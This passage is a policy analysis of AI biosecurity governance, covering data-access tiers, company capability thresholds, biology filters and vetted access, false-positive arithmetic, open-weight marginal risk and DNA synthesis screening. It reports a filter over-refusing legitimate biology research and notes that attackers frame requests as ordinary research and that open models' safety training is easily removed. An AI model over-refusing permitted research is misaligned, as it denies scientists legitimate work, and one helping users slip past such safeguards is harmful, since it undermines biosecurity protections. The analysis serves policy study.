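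The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) proposal is meant to address both problems. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) presented it in *Science* in February 2026, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) gave more detail the same month. The proposal sorts data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

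| Level | Broad kind of data | Who could use them | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered users | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Users with a verified identity | The above, plus hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
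| BDL-3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a specific purpose | The above, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on virus variants with pandemic potential that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who pass screening beforehand | The above, plus stricter identity checks and a record of where the data came from |

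In a secure research environment, researchers send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY works this way with health records in England. A secure environment for AI research would also need enough computing power to train large models. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking out the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, because publishing such a model could spread the ability the controls were meant to contain.

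An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many earlier US research policies, the rules would apply to private companies as well as government grantees. If Congress is slow to create such a system, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, could start with its own rules. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses enforcement through grant conditions.

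More than 100 researchers have endorsed controlling access to some data, but the number who support the five levels proposed in *Science* is unknown. Axios reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself, but according to the article's abstract, they endorsed an earlier statement that opposed using AI for deliberate harm, such as bioweapons development, and called for a system of data access control. The statement followed a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of recombinant DNA. Participants wrote a series of such statements, called entreaties, and each needed the support of at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Four researchers who had joined the entreaty on AI later co-wrote the *Science* article, which set out the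 levels.

### Data that are already public

Much of the data in the lower levels is already on the web, and nobody can withdraw it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and limit their proposed rules to newly created data, so the rules can't stop anyone from fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes that are already public.

Restrictions could still matter for data that don't exist yet. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia notes in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) that public databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few come with detailed measurements of what the virus does. BDL-3 and BDL-4 mostly concern such measurements. Producing them takes a laboratory, money and expertise, while copying a model takes almost none of these. Pannu calls data a potentially useful choke point for this reason in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive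 Revolution. Pannu also says that academic biology depends on openly shared models, which makes controls on models hard to introduce. If the most dangerous data were secure, developers could release models with less fear that someone might add those data later.

This is the strongest part of the case for data controls, but it depends on nearly every country with major biological laboratories adopting similar rules. A single laboratory can defeat the controls everywhere else by posting a dataset openly. Private companies are a further problem because governments know much less about the data these companies produce than about publicly funded work.

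The objection has less force against text filtering. Public papers stay available, but filtering is meant to stop a chatbot from finding the relevant ones and explaining them to a beginner. However, a filtered model with a good search tool can still do some of this.

### What a model could infer

A model that has learned enough general biology might infer what its developer removed from the training data. Pannu treats this as an empirical question and takes the poor results of Evo 2 and ESM3 on viral tasks as evidence that those models could not easily fill the gap. Later models might be able to. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their higher levels assume a model needs measurements of how viruses behave, but several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They say the levels will need revision if large amounts of ordinary sequence data prove to be enough.

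The harder problem with language models is that much of what a novice needs is not specific to weapons. The methods that Hong and colleagues tested, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, are routine in molecular biology. Filtering them out would make the model useless to most biologists, but if they stay, the model can still help novices with many of the steps where they fail. Text filtering can therefore withhold specialised knowledge, but it probably can't prevent novice uplift by itself. Anthropic likewise warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

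### The cost to research

Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay fully open and that the strictest controls would affect dozens of laboratories at most, but concedes that nobody has counted. Even if these guesses are right, the controls would heavily burden virologists, including some who work on vaccines and treatments.

Existing controls on human genetic data suggest how restrictions could burden researchers. NIH committees can take months to decide on access requests, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are almost impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included deadlines and appeals in their proposal because of these problems. Secure environments can also prevent researchers from sharing their models. All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health data from volunteers, lets researchers build a model inside its system but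 not take it out, according to the National Academies. Under the same rule, a virologist could publish findings but not share the model for others to test and improve.

Some supporters say that controlled access would help research. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) argues that American biological data are scattered across systems that don't work together, and proposes managed access as part of the solution. Pannu also thinks researchers would benefit from having pathogen data in one place with computing power attached. They probably would, but most of that benefit comes from organising the data, which a government could pay for without restricting access.

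Delays would matter most in an outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner imagines the BDL system operating in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, before most governments had begun emergency responses. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. Turner thinks many of those studies would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

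The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Turner replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how large the COVID-19 outbreak would become, so a panel would have had to decide before the evidence was clear, and possibly before it had met. Turner supports the BDL idea but wants an exception that works quickly and doesn't depend on a committee deliberating.

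An automatic exception for any new human virus would largely solve the timing problem, but it would make some of the most sensitive data permanently public. It also wouldn't cover everything vaccine designers need. Pannu explains in the interview that designers knew which viral protein to target in 2020 because other scientists had spent years studying the related virus that caused the SARS outbreak. An exception for the new virus alone would leave new research on related viruses restricted. Approving vaccine laboratories in advance would avoid much of the delay, but it wouldn't help a group that nobody had expected to need the data.

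### Investment and monitoring instead

The National Academies reached a different conclusion about data in their 2025 report, arguing that nobody can identify in advance which data points would let a model make dangerous predictions. Predicting whether a change makes a virus more harmful requires much the same information as confirming that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which the Academies consider impractical and more likely to hinder research.

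The report instead treats good biological data as a national strategic asset. It recommends that US agencies pay for public datasets designed for AI, maintain them well and record where the data came from. Turner describes this as investment combined with monitoring. The monitoring is the report's "if-then" strategy, and one likely trigger would be a major new dataset linking a virus's genes to how it spreads.

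The two positions overlap. Bloomfield and colleagues also want most data to stay open, and both groups regard data linking viral genes to dangerous traits as the most important to watch. The ESM3 and Evo 2 exclusions give each side some support. They show that leaving out viral data can make a model worse at virus-related tasks with little harm to its other abilities, but both developers had to remove broad categories of data, and vaccine researchers lost the same abilities as potential attackers.

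The main disagreement is about when to act. Monitoring works well if agencies can respond after a warning sign appears, as they can when a company hosts the model, but badly if the warning sign is a public dataset, because by then anyone may have copied it. An agency relying on monitoring would need to review the riskiest datasets while scientists were still planning them, and would need the power to delay publication. For that small group of datasets, the National Academies' approach would then look much like the BDL proposal.

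## The case for restricting deployment

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge in a model and control who uses the model and how, instead of filtering the training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do this with their leading models. Their argument starts from the close overlap between medical and harmful uses of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists can't make a live vaccine without growing the pathogen it protects against, and that they isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a blood pressure drug. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* makes the same point about AI skills such as guiding laboratory experiments, which could speed up research or help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats.

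The difference between a treatment and a weapon may often be the user's purpose, which a training-data filter can't take into account. A company that hosts a model can at least see the account, the questions and how a conversation develops. It can use the same model to give a hospital researcher an answer that it withholds from an anonymous user.

Supporters also want limits that a company can correct quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the rules for its biology filter, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the filter. By August 7, the new version had cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company could do this because the filter is a small, separate AI system. If Anthropic had instead removed biology from Fable 5's training data, it would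 have had to train the model further to restore that knowledge.

But a limit that a company can loosen in weeks gives the public no lasting guarantee. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That worry is reasonable, but a policy based on it allows competition to weaken the limits. These limits also work only while the company controls the model's weights.

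### From a threshold to a safeguard

The three companies decide when to impose limits in broadly the same way.

1. **Threshold.** The company describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection.
2. **Evaluation.** Its staff and outside experts test whether a new model has that ability. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level.
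3. **Decision.** Senior people judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and what protection it needs. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.
4. **Safeguards.** The company adds protections, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

The table compares the main thresholds for weapons in the Anthropic policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

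| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a known type of chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | None |
| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
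| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" with any CBRN weapon | No generative AI |

None of these thresholds is about complete beginners. OpenAI uses the word "novice", but its definition would exclude most of the English and philosophy graduates in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. It fits the biology undergraduates in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues much better. Google's wording refers to resources rather than training, so it could cover a skilled scientist with little money as well as an amateur.

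The thresholds are also vaguely worded. Anthropic's requires "significant" help and OpenAI's "meaningful" help, and neither company gives a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 5% of the participants with AI completed the core tasks, and OpenAI's text doesn't make clear whether a similar result on a real threat would meet its threshold.

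OpenAI measures the help its models give against a 2021 baseline, so a large total increase can't go unnoticed just because each model helps only slightly more than the last. Google's threshold also has a fixed baseline, but when Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold, it also considers what rivals offer. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google counts its own release as adding less risk. If each company reasoned this way about the others, the overall risk would still rise.

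The companies differ more in the levels they set above or below these thresholds. Anthropic has a higher threshold for novel weapons. A model would cross it if it could replace scarce experts, perhaps hundreds worldwide, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's higher threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can produce a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help. If a model reached it, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google has added a lower level for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

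Nuclear weapons get less attention than chemical and biological ones. An earlier Anthropic threshold, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's current thresholds cover only the first two. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks without setting a threshold for them. This is consistent with the view that expertise matters less where governments can guard the material needed for a weapon.

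### Acting before the evidence is clear

Anthropic's earlier policy required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. These protections were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic first activated them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did.

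Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* said the company would treat the product as having "High" biological capability, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI had never used that classification for biology before. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the decision precautionary and noted that OpenAI was concerned about experts as well as beginners.

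The case for precaution is that restricting a model too little could do far more harm than restricting it too much. A company can relax unnecessary limits that annoy customers, but no one can undo a successful attack. Waiting for a conclusive laboratory trial would also take a long time, since even the largest trial so far could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

Anthropic's later decisions depended heavily on judgement. In June 2026 the company treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the known-weapons threshold, although *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for weapons. It decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly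 help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

So Anthropic acted as though Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold because it was unsure, but when it was unsure about Mythos 5, it did not act as though that model had crossed the higher one. The practical difference may be small, because Anthropic plans to handle models that cross the novel-weapons threshold by applying its existing kinds of protection to a wider range of uses, and it already blocks most professional biology in the version it sells to the public. Still, a threshold constrains a company less if the company can decide case by case how to act when it is unsure whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition of the novel-weapons threshold among the year's changes to the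 policy.

By July 2026, Google had not declared that any of its models had crossed a threshold. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King of Google DeepMind said that Google's models had not reached the critical level, and that the company would not launch a model at that level without appropriate safeguards. Google's models may be less capable in biology than its rivals', its threshold may be higher, or its staff may have read similar evidence differently, and the published wording doesn't show which.

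### Trials run by the companies

The companies report most of their evidence in system cards, documents published with new models. Most participants in Anthropic's recent trials have been trained biologists rather than novices. This makes the trials useful for judging how much AI helps experts, on which independent research is scarce, but the lower thresholds describe people with less training than those tested.

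In 2025, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists a written virus-reconstruction task. Those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic ran another virology trial in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on that model's system card, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 out of 1 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. People who used Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6.

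These results point to a large improvement on paper, since the best average was about two and a half times the control group's. They also suggest that the typical plan would have failed, if the graders used "critical" in its usual sense. In a laboratory, an experienced person might notice and fix some of the mistakes.

In the November 2026 Mythos 5.2 exercise, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz quotes more of the results.

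| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Participants who said the virus task was impossible in the time without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Participants who said the same of the rare-earth task | 14 of 16 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to match the work without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the work seven or eight times as fast. But here too no group worked without the model, so the speedup is only an estimate. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. A beginner would be unlikely to catch these mistakes.

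In the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but asked what higher score would have crossed it, which the public has no way to know. Anthropic could have named that score in advance, even provisionally, and explained any decision to depart from it.

### What outsiders cannot check

System cards give scores and general descriptions of the tests, but they usually leave out the full tasks, the marking schemes and the participants' answers. Some of these omissions keep dangerous information from spreading. But Anthropic also removes some details of its training methods and partner organisations from its risk reports. A company could have commercial reasons to keep those details private, so readers can't always tell why something was left out.

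An outsider therefore can't re-mark the answers, check whether the control group tried as hard, or repeat the trial on the same model without its safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, makes the related criticism that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold dated from May 2026, two major releases earlier. The reviewers want Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and allow independent risk assessments. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, also wants independent evaluators to test models before release, instead of relying on what companies choose to disclose (Panjabi, 2026,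 *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*).

Evaluators can see sensitive material under the same restrictions as employees, so confidentiality is a weak objection to this proposal. Anthropic already aims to have credible outside parties review its risk reports, but reviewing a finished report is less demanding than rerunning the tests, and only rerunning them would catch a badly designed trial.

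### The layers of protection

A company that decides to limit a model usually combines several measures, because each is meant to catch what the others miss.

The simplest restriction is refusal by the model itself. Automated filters are separate systems that check requests and answers in case the model responds when it shouldn't. A filter doesn't have to end the conversation. When Anthropic's biology filter intervenes in Fable 5, it sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and answers instead.

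Account monitoring looks at behaviour over time, because a question that seems ordinary alone may look suspicious as part of a long series. A company can then investigate or close the account. Panjabi reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse and banned the accounts involved. One belonged to a researcher studying how the H5N1 influenza virus adapts to mammals. The disclosure shows that the company looks for misuse and acts on it, but not how many cases it missed. Such cases are hard to judge, because scientists who prepare for pandemics study the same question. Panjabi thinks it is useful to know what the AI could and could not have helped that researcher do.

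Vetted access restores abilities that the other measures remove, for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while approved life scientists can use Mythos with limits designed for professional research. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to defensive work. According to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the company announced Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 to help trusted developers prepare for pandemics.

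Axios reports that Google also gives selected researchers, governments and biosecurity groups wider access to its models, and classes this as a low-risk release under its framework. The framework lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a release to a small number of trusted testers. A small release limits the number of possible attackers but makes the choice of testers more important.

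### Why a good filter flags mostly innocent people

Very few people who ask a model about biology want to make a weapon, so even an accurate filter will mostly flag people who don't. Suppose 10 million people ask about biology in a month and 100 of them want to make a weapon. A filter that flags 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 95 malicious users and about 100,000 innocent ones.

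In general, the share of flagged users who are malicious is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of all users who are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious users the filter catches, and *f* is the share of innocent users it wrongly flags. Here *b* is 1 in 100,000. The table shows what happens as the filter makes fewer false accusations but catches the same 95 people.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number of innocent users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is malicious |
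|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 1 in 1,054 |
| 0.15% | 15,000 | 1 in 159 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

Reducing the share of innocent users flagged from 1% to 0.15% is an 85% cut, the same proportion that Anthropic reported for Fable 5. In this example, it spares about 85,000 innocent people a month, but more than 99% of the people still flagged are innocent. For half of flagged users to be malicious, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 105,000.

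The company's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy. Sending a student's question to a weaker model does little harm, so the company can accept many false alarms. Closing the student's account or calling the police on the same evidence would be indefensible.

A second check can justify stronger action. Suppose reviewers examine the flagged accounts in the middle row, clear 99% of the innocent users and confirm 90% of the malicious ones. About 150 innocent and 86 malicious users remain flagged, so more than a third of them are malicious. However, 14 or 15 of the original 100 malicious users now get through instead of five.

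An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If 12,000 of the 15,000 innocent people in the middle row come from a group of 20,000 pathogen researchers, the filter stops 60% of these researchers and only 0.03% of everyone else. A company could truthfully report an error rate of 0.15% while its filter blocked most of the people best placed to prevent a pandemic.

### Scientists who are refused

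Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that triggered Fable 5's filter as "sometimes comically" broad. The August update mainly helped with medical and educational questions, such as interpreting test results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

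That month Anthropic also announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the company said protein design and other research biology were not generally available in its most capable model. Most scientists therefore couldn't use the ability Anthropic had announced.

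Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that it let everyone else have Fable 5 sooner, since waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Mowshowitz adds that a biologist whom the filter stops is no worse off than before, because without it Anthropic would have offered only the weaker model. This answers the complaint that the filter took something away, but not the complaints that researchers fall behind competitors with access or that Anthropic could have had a vetting programme ready on the first day.

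Better training may reduce the conflict over time. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handled unsafe ones more safely. But those tests covered many subjects, and biology is one of the hardest because dangerous and legitimate requests can be nearly identical. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this by presenting their work as ordinary research. If so, a better filter can prevent obvious mistakes but can't determine a user's purpose from the question alone, so the company needs to know who is asking.

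Vetting applicants gives a private company the power to decide which scientists count as legitimate. A large pharmaceutical firm can easily show that it is real and has a biosafety office, but a small laboratory in a poorer country may find this harder. The company also has its own interests, since applicants may be valuable customers or work for a competitor.

The US government helped Anthropic develop the Life Sciences Verification Program, its vetting scheme for biologists. The government's involvement gives the choice of who gets access some public backing, but also brings in national politics. In September 2026 only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the programme as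 recently expanded and open to applications from organisations doing biomedical research.

Owens reports that Steph Guerra of RAND supports tiered access to the most easily misused datasets, so that legitimate scientists can still work with them. The Biosecurity Data Level proposal would set up a similar system, with guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. Companies could offer the same deadlines and appeals to people seeking access to their models, without waiting for a law. An appeal would matter most to scientists without a well-known employer, who have little influence over a company that turns them down.

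Vetting also can't exclude a qualified person who later turns to violence. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed any check on credentials. Vetted access gives the strongest tools to the most skilled people, the group that several of the experts quoted earlier consider the greatest danger. But vetted users give their real names and work on monitored accounts with looser safeguards, so an insider who planned an attack this way would leave more evidence than one who used a library.

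## The case for open models and controls on materials

A scientist whom a company refuses to vet can still download an open-weight model and run it without asking permission. Supporters of open models see this independence as a benefit, and they think the evidence so far doesn't justify restricting training data or public access. They believe governments can do more about biological weapons by guarding the materials and equipment an attacker needs, and by preparing for outbreaks.

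### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for measuring an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with the internet, closed models or older technology. They set out six steps for assessing it.

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, who might attempt it and what resources they have.
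2. **Existing risk.** Establish how serious the threat is without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe the laws and technical measures that already limit it.
4. **Marginal risk.** Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. **Ease of defence.** Ask how well defences could adapt, perhaps with help from open models.
6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions behind the answer.

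The core of the test adds one factor, for defences, to the earlier formula for extra successes:

extra successes = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of people who try, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are each person's chances of success without and with the new model if there were no defences, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful attempts that defences stop. The table uses invented figures, with *N* = 100 and *d* = 75%.

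| Baseline | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Extra successes before defences | Extra successes after defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | 6% | 4 | 1 |
| Internet and older open models | 5% | 6% | 1 | 0.25 |

Both rows describe the same model. The second row is the fairer guide to the effect of a single release, because blocking the new model would leave the older ones in circulation. A government also needs the first row, which shows the total increase over several releases, as OpenAI's 2021 baseline does.

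Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, from 2023, identified a threat but did not establish the existing risk, show that open models added to it, consider how easily defences could adapt, or set out its uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

This finding supports leaving open models unrestricted only if the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI put the burden on the opposite side when they added safeguards to models they could not show to be dangerous. The test doesn't settle who should bear the burden. Its designers acknowledge that it also doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen kinds of misuse.

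Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Still, the test does not always support openness. The paper concludes that open models considerably increase the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users can easily get around the safeguards and good defences are hard to find.

### The US government's 2024 decision

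NTIA used similar reasoning in its July 2024 report to President Biden on open weights. It recommended that, for the time being, the government monitor the risks instead of restricting open weights. Officials would collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the danger grew.

NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter stated that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons-related tasks than public sources on the internet. NTIA also doubted that information was the main obstacle, since an attacker would still need expertise, equipment and materials to produce a weapon. It accepted that a release is irreversible and that users can cheaply remove a model's safety training, but found the added risk too unclear to justify restrictions.

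It set this uncertain risk against several benefits.

- **Research.** Universities, nonprofits and individuals can study models they could never afford to train. Open weights also stay the same, whereas companies retire or update hosted models, as happened during the 2025 laboratory trial.
- **Privacy.** A hospital or security team can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential data to another company.
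- **Competition.** Small firms can build products on a model that someone else paid to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. They doubted, however, that open models would reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies.
- **Outside checks.** Independent auditors can test a model without relying on its developer's account. Some checks also require the training data, which developers of open models often keep private.

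These arguments mostly support releasing a model's weights, which a developer can do even after filtering its training data. EleutherAI, where one of the paper's authors works, supports both open weights and data filtering.

NTIA's claim that models offered no more help than the internet is out of date, because Zhang and colleagues measured gains on written and computer-based tasks. Its point about production has held up better in laboratory trials, though the trials were too small to settle it. NTIA's method could therefore lead to a different decision now. The method also works only if officials test a model before its release.

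### A 2026 answer to the newer evidence

Few people who play down restrictions on models still argue that AI adds nothing. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) accepts that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, uses protein design to show how fast this is changing. In 2022, about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a target worked. By 2025 about half did, so a small team can now make progress that once took a large one.

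Kaelber nevertheless thinks that slowing the leading models or strengthening their safeguards probably won't prevent biological threats, because the AI tools that matter most for this kind of design are not chatbots. These tools can't invent a wholly new virus, and their users still need the biology supply chain to make anything. The threat therefore resembles those from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and Kaelber thinks defence should centre on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. Kaelber also expects AI biology tools to produce cures before harms, which is a reason not to hold them back.

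This argument mainly concerns people who can already use specialist tools, and it is not a defence of open weights as such. It gives a good reason to doubt that chatbot safeguards are enough, but it is less informative about beginners who rely on a chatbot for advice. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) gives more weight to that advice, stating that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen.

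Both accounts emphasize what happens outside the model. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses.

### What synthesis screening checks

Many laboratories buy DNA and RNA made to order instead of producing their own, and synthesis screening checks those orders. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) describes a mandatory system in which suppliers would verify that the customer is a legitimate researcher, compare the order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and keep a record so that investigators could trace it later. Guerra, lead author on RAND's 2026 biosecurity strategy, wants the same rules to apply to sales of machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

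Supporters of open models have a particular reason to want better screening. Suppose it raised the share of attempts that defences stop in the invented example from 75% to 90%. The table shows the expected number of successes from 100 attempts, with internet access alone as the baseline.

| | Defences stop 75% | Defences stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new model | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| With the new model | 1.5 | 0.6 |

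Better screening offsets nearly all of the added risk from the model, and it also stops attackers who never used AI. But the risk in this example is lowest when models are restricted too, so restricting them still helps. The example also assumes that AI doesn't help anyone get past the screening.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that researchers found screening tools did not reliably catch some AI-designed sequences, and then patched the gap. The underlying weakness is the reliance on fixed lists, because a new sequence may work like a dangerous one without closely resembling it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says efforts to widen the lists could quickly fall behind, and recommends funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The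 long-term goal is to judge a sequence by what it could do.

### Where the law requires screening

In January 2026, US federal law did not require DNA sellers to screen their orders, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief from ARI, an advocacy group that wants screening to be required. In September, Guerra still described mandatory screening as a proposal. Many companies screen voluntarily. ARI quotes the head of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, as saying that the vast majority of suppliers are "good actors" but some are not.

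Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (U.S. Senate) describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader biosecurity system.

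The bill has unusually wide support. Franz (2026) reports agreement across parties and from industry in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, and Guerra says that in June the chief executives of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening. A common rule would suit responsible suppliers, who now pay for checks that competitors can skip. It would also suit AI companies, because screening puts part of the burden of preventing misuse on another industry.

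ARI also says that about 100,000 people worldwide can already engineer pandemic viruses. That number should be treated with caution, since the two specialists Olvera asked about the United States alone gave estimates more than a hundredfold apart. Screening could be worthwhile even if far fewer people have the skill, because it is a cheap check on a small number of dangerous orders.

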